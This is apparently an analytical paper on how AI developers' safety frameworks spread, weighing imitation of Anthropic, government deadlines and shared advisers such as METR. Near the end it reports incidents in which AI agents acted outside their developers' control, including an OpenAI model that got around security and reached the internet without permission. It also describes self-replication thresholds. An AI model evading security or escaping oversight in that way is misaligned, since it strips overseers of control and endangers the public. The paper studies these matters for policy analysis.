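Anthropic counts other companies' classifiers among the successes of its policy, but OpenAI was studying whether models could help people obtain dangerous weapons before that policy existed. Before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it had outside testers compare the model with ordinary search engines on questions about these weapons. In some cases GPT-4 shortened the research by several hours without losing accuracy, although OpenAI concluded that access to the model alone was not enough to let someone obtain such a weapon. These results gave OpenAI its own reason to think, two years later, that a much better model might be dangerous.

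OpenAI was also following its own 2023 framework, which required strong safeguards before the release of a model with high biological capability. If OpenAI took that rule partly from Anthropic, Anthropic's influence dates from 2023, and Anthropic's decision in May 2025 may have added little to that influence.

Each company added biological safeguards when a particular model had done well on biology tests. Government pressure doesn't explain that timing, although the EU's duties on providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Pressure like that applied at Seoul reached companies whatever their models could do, and it led Cohere and Naver, as well as the leading companies, to produce documents. The biological safeguards fit a shared technical problem better, because such a problem affects only companies whose models are good enough to have it.

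Anthropic's example could still have mattered to companies whose test results were ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high, and a longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. A company in that position could defend releasing its model with or without the safeguards. Anthropic chose to activate them, and it became harder for the next company with an ambiguous result to release its model without them. OpenAI also acted without definitive evidence that its model could help a novice cause severe harm. It is unknown whether OpenAI would have been as cautious if Anthropic had decided the other way.

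By the time Claude Opus 4 was released, the companies had a common channel for ideas about the problem as well as facing the same problem. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had launched an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Ten days before the release, the Forum published *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), which describes a "current consensus" on when a model's biological abilities call for further testing or stronger safeguards.

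### Where governments got the idea

British officials wrote in October 2023 that several companies were already practicing responsible capability scaling, but only Anthropic had published a policy for it by then. The most serious objection to the view that companies responded to the same pressure is therefore that officials may have taken the idea from Anthropic and passed it on to the others.

The timing makes this possible. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) says the company sent its answers in a letter dated 5 October, three weeks before officials published their guidance. The government also says it worked with companies, academics and civil society throughout the drafting. Anthropic hoped its policy would serve as a guide for other developers and a prototype for regulation, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a speech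 about it at the Bletchley summit in November.

Officials list nine areas in their request, but Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) refers to seven. The list may have grown after the first letters went out, or Google DeepMind may have grouped the areas differently. If responsible capability scaling was added later, the case that officials took it from Anthropic would be much stronger.

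Other evidence suggests that officials did more than repeat Anthropic's policy. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) compared the policy with the guidance and found that the guidance went further on several points. Officials wanted companies to inform the government when a model crossed a risk threshold, whereas Anthropic's policy mentioned consulting governments only in an extreme case. The researchers also thought Anthropic should bring in outside verification earlier and define its thresholds more precisely. Officials must have taken these points from other sources or thought of them themselves.

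The influence may even have run from the government to Anthropic. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomes the British government's support for the practice, says it would like all leading developers to adopt such policies, and adds that "this motivated" the publication of its own. This most naturally means that Anthropic published its policy to encourage other developers. But Donelan had spoken about responsible scaling by late September, and she sent her request in the same month that Anthropic published, so Anthropic may have known what officials hoped to see.

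A year later, Google DeepMind's safety researchers described the company's framework as following "the approach of responsible capability scaling", the government's term, and as similar to the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI (Google DeepMind, 2024). That wording is consistent with Google DeepMind responding to officials, following its competitors, or seeing no need to distinguish between the two.

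At Seoul, governments asked the rest of the industry to do what three companies had already done. METR points out that three of the sixteen signatories had already released detailed policies, and the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says that developers would publish frameworks "unless they have already done so". California's SB 53 has more mixed origins. The California State Assembly's analysis traces it to the vetoed bill and to the report of a working group that Newsom set up after the veto, while Anthropic says that voluntary policies, including its own, helped to inform the law.

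Even if governments borrowed the idea of capability thresholds from Anthropic, they added a public deadline and later a fine, which Anthropic could not have imposed. The Seoul commitments probably determined the date of Cohere's framework, regardless of where officials first heard of the idea. How much credit Anthropic should get for that is a separate question. Government pressure is least able to explain the idea itself, which was missing from the White House commitments in July 2023 but had reached both Anthropic and British ministers by the end of September. ARC Evals may have been the link between Anthropic and the ministers.

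## The case that shared advisers and staff carried the idea

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the third version of Anthropic's policy, recalls collaborating with METR (then called ARC Evals) in 2023 "to develop and pitch the basic idea" of Responsible Scaling Policies. He began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, and joined full-time in January 2025.

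METR said in its September 2023 proposal that it hoped more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Karnofsky says one of his aims was to make regulation easier by first getting many major developers to adopt, or at least endorse, the same precautions.

In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), says METR formulated the idea in early 2023 with input from Paul Christiano and other advisers, several months before Anthropic published anything about it. METR has an interest in saying so, but when Anthropic announced its policy, it also credited ARC Evals, as METR was then called, with "originating and spearheading" the broader framework "which inspired our approach". Anthropic benefited from associating itself with an independent evaluator, but it also gave up credit for inventing the idea,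 so its statement is fairly good evidence.

### A senator, a minister and the first adopter

METR says in its proposal that it had consulted several parties. The footnote to that remark cites Donelan's speech, a press release from a California state senator and Anthropic's announcement. METR doesn't explicitly say that these were the parties it had consulted. If they were, one small nonprofit had advised the first adopter, a regulator and a legislator within the same few months.

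There is good evidence that advisers carried the idea to the senator, Scott Wiener. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, published by his office, describes SB 294, an outline bill he introduced to attract comments before writing the full text. The bill would have required AI labs "to practice responsible scaling" and to tell the state which risks they were testing for, how they would respond to warning signs, and when they would consider it dangerous to add new capabilities. His office says it consulted Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which then included ARC Evals, on the bill.

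TIME reported on Wiener's bill on 13 September 2023, six days before Anthropic published its policy, so he can't have taken the idea from the published policy, although he might have heard about Anthropic's plans privately. He later wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, so some of the legal pressure on companies may have the same origin as Anthropic's policy.

For Donelan, the evidence is less direct. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a unit in her department, announced on 7 September that Christiano had joined its advisory board and that ARC Evals was one of its first partners. The department needed such help because in June it employed only one researcher with frontier AI experience. On 25 September, Donelan said she hoped companies would agree on their approach to "something that we call responsible capability scaling", according to LBC's *Tech Secretary hoping for agreement over AI safety ‘smoke alarm’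 at summit* (2023). Christiano also sat on the expert panel that commented on the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the November summit.

None of this shows who gave Donelan the phrase. Her officials could have adapted it from the title of Anthropic's policy, which had been public for six days. But her department was already working with the people Anthropic credited with the idea, so it did not need to learn of the idea from Anthropic.

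### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI took from the advisers

Google DeepMind acknowledged several possible influences on its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. It wrote that the framework was informed by "the broader conversation on Responsible Capability Scaling", and cited in a footnote the British government's guidance, METR's proposal, Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's work on preparedness.

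In the acknowledgements, Google thanked METR for contributing its expertise on responsible capability scaling, and it thanked no other outside organisation by name. This shows that METR helped directly, whereas the footnote shows only that Google knew about the other documents. Google didn't say what METR contributed. The lack of thanks to Anthropic doesn't mean that Anthropic's policy mattered less, because Google would not normally thank a competitor.

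The autonomy threshold can be traced further back, to ARC Evals, which specialised in testing whether a model could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles. ARC Evals called this autonomous replication and adaptation. Anthropic developed its own autonomy test in consultation with ARC Evals and Christiano. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "critical" level of autonomy if, among other things, it can survive and replicate in the wild at a profit. A model reaches Google DeepMind's first autonomy threshold if it can acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

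A shared source is a better explanation than imitation for this part of OpenAI's framework, although these rules look as if OpenAI and Google DeepMind had copied Anthropic. OpenAI knew about the danger from ARC itself. It gave ARC early access to GPT-4 to test the model's ability to replicate itself, and ARC found early versions ineffective at this. OpenAI then released GPT-4 six months before Anthropic published its policy. The case for a shared source is weaker for Google DeepMind, which published after both rivals and after several companies had promised the White House that they would test for self-replication.

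### Templates, papers and people

METR also made its ideas easy to reuse. With its 2023 proposal, it published sample language for each of five parts of a good policy: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. It also gave guidance on much simpler policies for developers that were not pushing the frontier. METR's *Published company policies* now includes two example drafts, one for "pre-frontier" AI, and an invitation for labs considering a policy to get in touch. METR calls the drafts illustrative and says they are not recommendations. A company that started from one could still produce a policy much like Anthropic's without having read Anthropic's, so similar wording may not mean that one company copied another.

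Companies drew on RAND, an American research organisation, as well as METR. Painter says RAND's report on protecting model weights has strongly influenced many companies' policies. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, has five security levels and gives the approximate RAND equivalent for four of them. If another company's security levels resemble Google DeepMind's, both companies may have used RAND's rather than one copying the other.

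The idea also came partly from people inside the companies. Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind led *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a May 2023 paper whose co-authors included staff from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Christiano. They argued that developers should test models for dangerous capabilities and use the results to decide whether to train them further, whether to release them and how well to secure them. Much of the reasoning behind safety frameworks was therefore in print four months before Anthropic published one. Shevlane and two of his co-authors, Lewis Ho and Allan Dafoe, later worked on Google DeepMind's framework.

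The paper makes it harder to give METR all the credit. If ARC Evals had never existed, people at the three companies that published first would still have been thinking about the same tests and decisions. But their policies might not have taken the same form, in which a company says in advance which results would make it stop. Painter himself says that many people have built on METR's ideas and that the companies have proposed their own ideas about how such policies should work.

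People also moved between these organisations. Christiano had run OpenAI's language model alignment team before he co-founded ARC. The British taskforce recruited researchers with experience at DeepMind and Microsoft. Jan Leike was co-leading OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligent systems in October 2023 and left for Anthropic the following May. But some moves came too late to have caused the first frameworks. Leike changed companies after both companies had published their frameworks, and Karnofsky joined Anthropic more than a year after its first policy. Staff movement can explain why the companies shared assumptions about what to worry about, but there is no good evidence that a new employee brought a framework or a particular rule from one company to another.

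The people writing the later frameworks also had chances to exchange ideas. In September 2024, between the Seoul and Paris summits, the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) announced an invitation-only conference where companies and researchers would work on designing and implementing frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provided another channel. By October 2023 it had a working group on how labs could confidentially tell each other about dangerous capabilities.

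### What a shared profession predicts

This is what DiMaggio and Powell call normative isomorphism, in which organisations grow alike because their staff belong to the same profession. Members of a profession tend to choose the same solution even when nobody requires it and no competitor has tried it. DiMaggio and Powell were thinking mainly of established professions with university degrees and formal associations. AI safety in 2023 was much less formal, but also very small. Christiano's name appears in Anthropic's policy, METR's proposal, Wiener's press release and two British government documents, all from September and October 2023.

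The field is so small that evidence about it can come from colleagues of the people involved. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) write in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* that METR played "a crucial role in popularizing the concept". They work at GovAI, not at METR or an AI company. But Anderljung and Christiano were both co-authors of Shevlane's, so Anderljung's view is more that of a well-informed colleague than an outsider.

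If professional ties spread the idea, it should have reached people who had no competitive reason to follow Anthropic and were under no pressure to adopt a framework. Wiener's bill fits this prediction very well. He was not competing to build AI models, and his bill was itself a source of pressure on companies to adopt frameworks.

If METR's advice spread the idea, the companies closest to METR should also have the frameworks most like its proposal, whoever their competitors and governments are. METR says it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. All five have capability thresholds, but this is weak evidence, because thresholds are so common among the twelve frameworks that five chosen at random would all have them about 16% of the time. METR also has most reason to work with the companies that build the most capable models, and those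 companies have most reason to set thresholds. Some of the pilots may have taken place after the companies wrote their frameworks.

A proper test would require the dates when METR advised each company. Researchers who studied how takeover defences spread could look up which companies had directors in common, but there is no equivalent public record of conversations with an adviser.

A third prediction is that companies that depend on the same adviser will revise their frameworks together when the adviser's views change, without waiting for a rival or a government to act. Painter says he now worries less about models that copy themselves and more about models that automate AI research, a danger he remembers as missing from the initial policies. Yet OpenAI's first framework listed fully autonomous AI research by a model as a critical risk, and Google DeepMind's set two thresholds for automating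 such research. METR's 2023 proposal had mentioned the danger only briefly. The companies therefore seem to have given it more weight than their adviser did at first, which fits the idea that the profession had several sources of ideas better than the idea that one adviser supplied them all.

### Why the idea still needed a first adopter

The main objection to giving the advisers most of the credit for the spread is that they could only recommend a policy, and a company had to be the first to adopt one. According to Painter's dates, METR had its idea by early 2023, but no company published a policy based on it until September. In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic says that it adopted its policy partly to turn high-level safety concepts into practical guidelines and to "demonstrate their viability as possible standards". Until a company had done that, a sceptical executive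 could say that METR's proposal was written by people who had never had to ship a product.

The advisers seem to have understood that one company's safety policy could lead others to adopt similar ones. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) says he had been refining the idea and advocating for it, and praises Anthropic's policy for its concrete test results and security goals. He wanted pressure on other developers to adopt policies at least as good. Karnofsky says that, in his experience, policymakers care a great deal about which precautions are feasible without slowing the industry down, so it is much easier for them to require something that companies already do.

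If Anthropic had refused, another company might have been the first adopter. METR was talking to other parties, and OpenAI was soon preparing its own policy, so METR could have kept pitching and might have persuaded OpenAI some months later. But OpenAI might also have been harder to persuade without a rival's policy in front of it. The public record of METR's advice doesn't settle this, because METR has described its proposal in detail but not how each company responded.

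The advisers' contribution is also difficult to separate from Anthropic's. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration", and some of ARC Evals' slightly later proposal may have come from that collaboration. If so, a company that followed METR's sample language was partly following Anthropic, perhaps without knowing it.

By the Paris summit, METR had another way of passing on what companies had done. Painter says that METR directly advises many companies, and that their staff already know a lot about information security. In his experience, they need to know "what is common in the commitments that other companies are making". When METR tells them, a company can imitate its rivals without studying their policies itself.

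## What the dates of adoption and retreat can show

Anthropic published the first safety framework, so it can't have copied another company's published framework. Publishing first proves little else, because a company decides to write a policy well before it publishes one, and outsiders rarely learn when it decided. A company that drafts slowly can publish after another company even if it had the idea first.

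### Plans before publication

Earlier announcements fill part of this gap for Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), dated 8 March, includes a plan to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain capability only if the company could meet safety standards. Anthropic turned this plan into a published policy 195 days later.

Five weeks after Anthropic's policy appeared, OpenAI announced its own plan, which it called a Risk-Informed Development Policy. The policy would cover tests of dangerous capabilities, a range of protective actions and a structure for oversight. The Preparedness Framework, published 53 days after that announcement, covers much the same topics.

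The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI depends on which dates we compare. OpenAI published its framework 90 days after Anthropic published its own, but announced it 232 days after Anthropic announced its plan.

If OpenAI started only when Anthropic published its policy on 19 September, it had 37 days before its own announcement to settle on an approach, choose four areas of risk and find someone to lead a new team. That is possible but fast for a large company, so OpenAI had probably begun some of the work earlier. An earlier start is consistent with OpenAI responding to the White House commitments of July, which it mentions in the announcement. It is also consistent with imitation, because Anthropic's plan had been public since March and OpenAI could have copied the intention before the policy was published. METR could have prompted both companies, since by Painter's account it formulated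 the idea in early 2023.

Most of the later companies made no comparable announcement. Microsoft published in February 2025, but it might have decided to do so in the week after the Seoul summit or several months later.

### Why adoption curves are shaped like an S

Researchers who study how a practice spreads often plot the share of organisations that have adopted it over time. The line usually rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off, like a stretched S. Imitation is a natural explanation, because at first there are few adopters to copy, later there are many, and in the end hardly anyone is left to copy them.

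In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass expressed this idea in an equation for the sales of new consumer products:

d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*)

Here *F* is the share of companies that have already adopted, and 1 − *F* is the share that have not. The coefficient *p* measures the effect of outside influences such as advertising, and *q* measures the effect of earlier adopters. If *p* is 0.02 a month and *q* is 0.4 a month, companies adopt at a rate of 2% a month at the start. Once half have adopted, the other half adopt at a rate of 22% a month. The total grows fastest just before the halfway point, then slows as fewer companies are left to adopt.

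Companies that differ in readiness can produce the same S-shaped curve without imitating each other. Suppose twelve companies begin drafting on the same day and never look at each other's work. Two finish in the first six months, four in each of the next two half-years, and two in the last, so the running total goes from 2 to 6 to 10 to 12. Fitting Bass's equation to these dates would still give a large *q*. A large *q* shows that adoption sped up, and imitation is only one possible reason.

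The economist Peyton Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, looked for sharper tests in how adoption accelerates. He worked out how several processes would shape the adoption curve, allowing for differences between adopters.

The simplest process is inertia, in which each company adopts at its own constant rate and ignores the others. The quick ones go first, so the pace of adoption can only fall. If adoption speeds up, inertia alone can't explain it.

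In contagion, people adopt because they come into contact with earlier adopters. The pace of adoption can rise only until half the population has adopted. Each new adopter can influence others but also leaves one fewer person to influence, and past the halfway point the second effect is larger.

Young also considered social influence, in which each adopter waits until enough others have adopted, and social learning, in which each waits until the experience of earlier adopters looks good enough. Under either process, adoption can keep accelerating after half the group has adopted if many members have roughly the same threshold.

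These tests are better at distinguishing kinds of influence than at distinguishing influence from outside pressure. The test for inertia assumes that each company's adoption rate stays constant, but a deadline raises every company's rate at once.

### The two summits and the months between them

Only Google DeepMind published its first framework shortly before the Seoul summit, four days before it began. Six companies published their first frameworks in the nine days ending on the last day of the Paris summit, and Nvidia followed six days later. If the eleven frameworks after Anthropic's had appeared at random over those seventeen months, a nine-day period would have contained 0.2 of them on average.

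The Seoul and Paris summits both brought ministers, journalists and AI executives together to discuss safety. Companies had promised to publish by the Paris summit but had no such deadline for Seoul. The rush to publish in February 2025 is therefore good evidence that the deadline mattered, not just the attention a summit brings.

The period between the summits is a better test of imitation. If companies were copying each other, new frameworks should have kept appearing between deadlines, and at a faster rate as the number of examples grew. If they were responding to the deadlines, we would expect a lull and then a rush before the next one. If a shared adviser influenced them, we would expect neither pattern, since each company would publish once the adviser had persuaded it and it had finished drafting.

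Naver and Magic published their first safety frameworks within six weeks of the Seoul summit. No other company published its first framework for the next 216 days, although there were already five to copy.

By a rough calculation, the 216-day lull is clearly harder to explain if imitation was the main force. If a company's chance of publishing on a given day was proportional to the number of frameworks already public (Bass's equation with *p* set to zero), the twelve companies' dates up to July 2024 imply that each public framework added about 0.075 percentage points to that chance. At that rate, the probability that none of the remaining seven would publish for 216 days is about 0.3%. If earlier frameworks had no effect and the daily chance was constant, the probability is about 12%. Both rates are very loose estimates because they rest on only four dates.

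However, the deadline could have caused both the lull and the rush. A company that had promised a document by February had little reason to publish it in October if it could use the extra time and announce the result at a summit. Some of the seven may have wanted a framework because of Anthropic's example, finished a draft early and held it until the summit. The dates can't rule this out, and they are better evidence of why companies published in February than of why they were willing to promise a framework.

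Young's test for contagion gives an equally limited result. Meta was the sixth of the twelve to publish, on 3 February, and the next five followed at gaps of three, two, one, one and one days. Adoption accelerated after the halfway point, which cannot happen under contagion. But if the population is the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments, the halfway point came on 10 February, when this run of publications was nearly over. The result depends on which companies count as potential adopters, and there are too few of them to give a smooth curve to test.

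The Seoul deadline does not explain when the first five frameworks were published. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before the Seoul commitments existed, and Naver and Magic published theirs more than seven months before the deadline. Imitation could therefore explain more about the timing of these five frameworks than about the timing of later ones.

### Permission to follow a reckless rival

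Several companies that promise to hold back dangerous models have also adopted a clause that lets them weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases such a model. The clause appeared in different frameworks at different times, so its history is a useful test of whether companies copied each other or responded to the same causes.

METR's September 2023 proposal allowed for such an exception. Anthropic's first policy, published a week earlier, had a narrow version. Williams and Freund explain that it allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic added the broader clause, which covered any rival nearing one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, on 15 October 2024. It also promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would press the US government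 to regulate the risk.

OpenAI added its own clause exactly six months later. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

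Google DeepMind was next. According to Zhu, the September 2025 version of its framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. The previous version had no such provision.

A company can add a clause to its framework only when it revises the framework, so the order of adoption may not reflect the order in which the companies decided to add the clause, even though it looks like imitation spreading from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to Google DeepMind. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, whereas OpenAI had revised its framework just once. If OpenAI had wanted the clause in January 2024, about nine months before Anthropic broadened its own, the clause would still be dated April 2025. The six-month gap is therefore between two revisions, and the decisions may have been closer together, further apart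 or in the opposite order.

Google DeepMind's dates are more informative because it revised its framework more often. It published a new version in February 2025, sixteen weeks after Anthropic broadened its clause, but added nothing similar. It added such a clause seven months later, after OpenAI had adopted one. So if Google DeepMind was imitating anyone, it was probably not responding to Anthropic alone. OpenAI's decision may have made the clause acceptable, or competition may have become harder to ignore during 2025.

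A shared source could also explain why the clause spread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both cited METR's proposal in their first frameworks, so they could have known about the exception without taking it from Anthropic. The problem is also obvious to any company that makes a burdensome promise its rivals have not made.

Critics of OpenAI's clause blamed competition. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, as saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions. Neither critic had evidence about how OpenAI drafted the clause. If competition was the motive, though, OpenAI and Anthropic could have reached similar clauses separately because they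 faced the same competitors.

The rules also differ in when they apply. Anthropic could act when a rival was close to a threshold, while OpenAI could act only after the rival had released a system. OpenAI seems to have written its own rule, even if it knew of Anthropic's. A shared problem and a shared source explain the clause at least as well as imitation does, so the order of the dates is only weak evidence of imitation.

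### Anthropic's retreat in February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to pause if it could not keep the risks from its models acceptably low. It also turned some requirements, including security strong enough to stop governments from stealing its models, into recommendations for the whole industry. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's default had been strong future safeguards, which it reserved the right to lower if competitors did not match them. Its default is now weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

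In return it added the Risk Reports, due every three to six months, and the Roadmap, whose goals are not binding.

A company's retreat from its safety commitments can help show whether rivals copy it or respond to the same causes. Anthropic's example, government requests and METR's advice all encouraged companies to adopt frameworks, so the timing of adoption can't show which mattered. These pressures diverged in February 2026, when Anthropic was loosening its promises just after California had begun to require frameworks by law. If rivals imitate Anthropic, they should have loosened theirs too. If they respond mainly to governments, we would expect them to keep their commitments or add new ones.

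#### How Zhu measured the revisions

The best evidence on what rivals did is Zhu's September 2026 study of framework revisions. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies and traced 710 commitments. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected a commitment's scope, trigger, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a promise at the same strength is not.

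Zhu then classed each material change as strengthening a commitment, weakening it, removing it, moving it to another document or adding a new one. Of the 306 changes that were not additions, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or moved a commitment. The share is still 70% if we exclude changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment, which Zhu counted as weakenings.

Zhu also checked whether readers could learn of each change from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. The eight pairs that had such an account contained 392 material changes. The accounts left out 118 of these and gave only the general subject of another 134, not what had changed or in which direction. Zhu calls the combined share, 64%, the silent revision rate. The rate was 70% for weakenings and 52% for strengthenings.

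Language models from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding and the later checks, and no person coded the changes independently of Zhu. Different models agreed closely on the direction of changes but less well on whether companies had announced them. The finding that most changes weakened commitments is therefore more reliable than the exact share of changes that companies did not announce. The counts also give every commitment equal weight, so dropping a promise to pause training counts the same as relaxing a timetable for reviews.

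Companies rarely say clearly that they have weakened a commitment, so their announcements are a poor guide to when a retreat began. Anthropic softened its pause commitment in October 2024. It had promised to pause scaling or delay deployment if its safeguards fell behind, but the revised text promised only to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Anthropic's account of the revision did not mention the change. A rival could have followed Anthropic from that month if it had compared the two texts, but it would not have learned of a retreat from announcements alone until Anthropic's most public one, in February 2026. Rivals were loosening their frameworks well before then. OpenAI's revision of April 2025 weakened, removed or moved 30 of the 32 existing commitments that it changed materially.

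#### What rivals changed afterwards

Four rivals published new versions of their frameworks between Anthropic's revision and Zhu's study. The table gives Zhu's counts of their material changes.

| Company | New version | Days after Anthropic's | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7 April 2026 | 42 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind | 17 April 2026 | 52 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
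| xAI | 30 June 2026 | 126 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Naver | 7 July 2026 | 133 | 11 | 4 | 9 |

The other seven did not revise their frameworks in that period. OpenAI published a separate document to comply with the law, but left its Preparedness Framework unchanged. Microsoft had revised its framework at the start of February, before Anthropic did.

Rivals did not generally follow Anthropic's retreat. In the revisions they published before 24 February 2026, 75 of 100 material changes to existing commitments were weakenings, removals or moves. In the revisions they published afterwards, 52 of 89 were, or 58%. If rivals had been imitating the retreat, this share should have risen, but it fell. The fall does not show that Anthropic's retreat made other companies stricter, because different companies revised in the two periods and xAI accounts for much of the later total. Google DeepMind, the closest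 competitor among the four, strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

Meta's change looks most like imitation. The company had said it would not release a model with "high" risk, but six weeks after Anthropic's revision it said it could release one if safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower. But OpenAI had used much the same rule since 2023, so Meta was adopting an existing practice. Meta's new document also runs to more than forty pages and contains 57 new commitments, so the company had very probably begun drafting it before Anthropic announced its retreat.

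Several of the weakenings look more like responses to the law. Zhu found that Microsoft had changed its promised framework review from every six months to at least every twelve. Microsoft said in its changelog that it was aligning the schedule with "regulatory obligations", and the EU's Code of Practice requires an assessment at least every twelve months. xAI had said it would deploy a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. It replaced that limit with general criteria for "systemic risk", a term from the EU's AI Act. Legal pressure can therefore weaken a framework if a company that had promised more than the law requires lowers its commitments to match, so a weaker commitment is not by itself a sign of imitation.

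There is less evidence on whether rivals copied Anthropic's new reports. When Anthropic introduced them, Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier company explained in such a structured way why it had decided to go ahead with a model. By November, OpenAI had at least a partial parallel. According to 凤凰网's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that OpenAI had been assessing the risks of its internal training and deployment since the summer.

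OpenAI may have taken that idea from the Risk Reports, which also cover some internal models. But Williams and Freund point out that the reports resemble what California and the EU's Code already expect from companies, so OpenAI had a legal reason to do similar work. A rival adopting a Roadmap would be better evidence of imitation, because the Roadmap is less similar to what the law requires, but no rival is known to have done so.

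### The proposals of 30 November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both called for limits on how fast AI develops. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that proposed legislation and announced that the company had delayed training its next model. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) first reported on the essay at 14:07 UTC. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay later that day. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) covered it by 19:18 UTC. The first reports on the two essays were about five hours apart.

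Simple copying can't explain a policy essay written so quickly, and the two proposals differ in substance. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a managed pace for the most capable models. One suggested speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones. Anthropic began with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

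OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* starts from the question of how capable AI should become relative to people. Altman and Brockman proposed a ceiling on capability that would rise as safety methods improved, and shared standards that developers would have to meet before passing each new level.

OpenAI had also published much of the groundwork for its proposal before Amodei's essay. On 18 November, 凤凰网 reports, OpenAI described its safety controls from training to release. Four days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree not to exceed certain capability levels until their monitoring and safeguards had reached defined milestones. The core of OpenAI's proposal was public eight days before Amodei's.

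OpenAI could still have chosen the hour of publication in response to Anthropic. But it had another reason to publish that day, because it was the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

The few hours between the essays are probably the wrong interval to study, because Amodei had already argued in September that companies must slow the improvement of their models (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably within days. OpenAI therefore had about eleven weeks to develop its own version of an idea that it knew Anthropic supported, which is long enough for imitation.

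But the companies shared an interest in slowing down before Amodei's September essay. By mid-July, Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each proposed rules for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, Hassabis wanted an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, and Altman wanted an international forum led by the United States.

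Later that month, staff at several companies signed a joint statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Amodei and Pachocki, the men behind the central ideas in both November proposals. They signed the statement four months before those proposals. Given this shared source, we don't need to assume that either copied the other.

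Fortune (2026) reported in early September that both companies had also paused training after incidents in which AI agents acted outside their developers' control. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around the company's security and reached the internet without permission, as Lotz describes. These incidents would have given Anthropic and OpenAI reason to discuss slower development even if they had ignored each other's essays. But the Fortune article also observed that the two companies appeared to be competing to show more attention to safety. Incidents that alarm both companies can start such a competition, after which each company also responds to the other.

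Amodei believes that competition spreads safety practices, partly through hiring. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He has an obvious stake in this account. The process would also take at least one round of hiring, so it might help explain how practices spread over months, but not why two proposals appeared on the same day.

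The companies may also have coordinated, which would differ from both imitation and separate responses to the same pressure. Coordination would easily explain proposals issued together. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that this agreement could have harmed paying subscribers.

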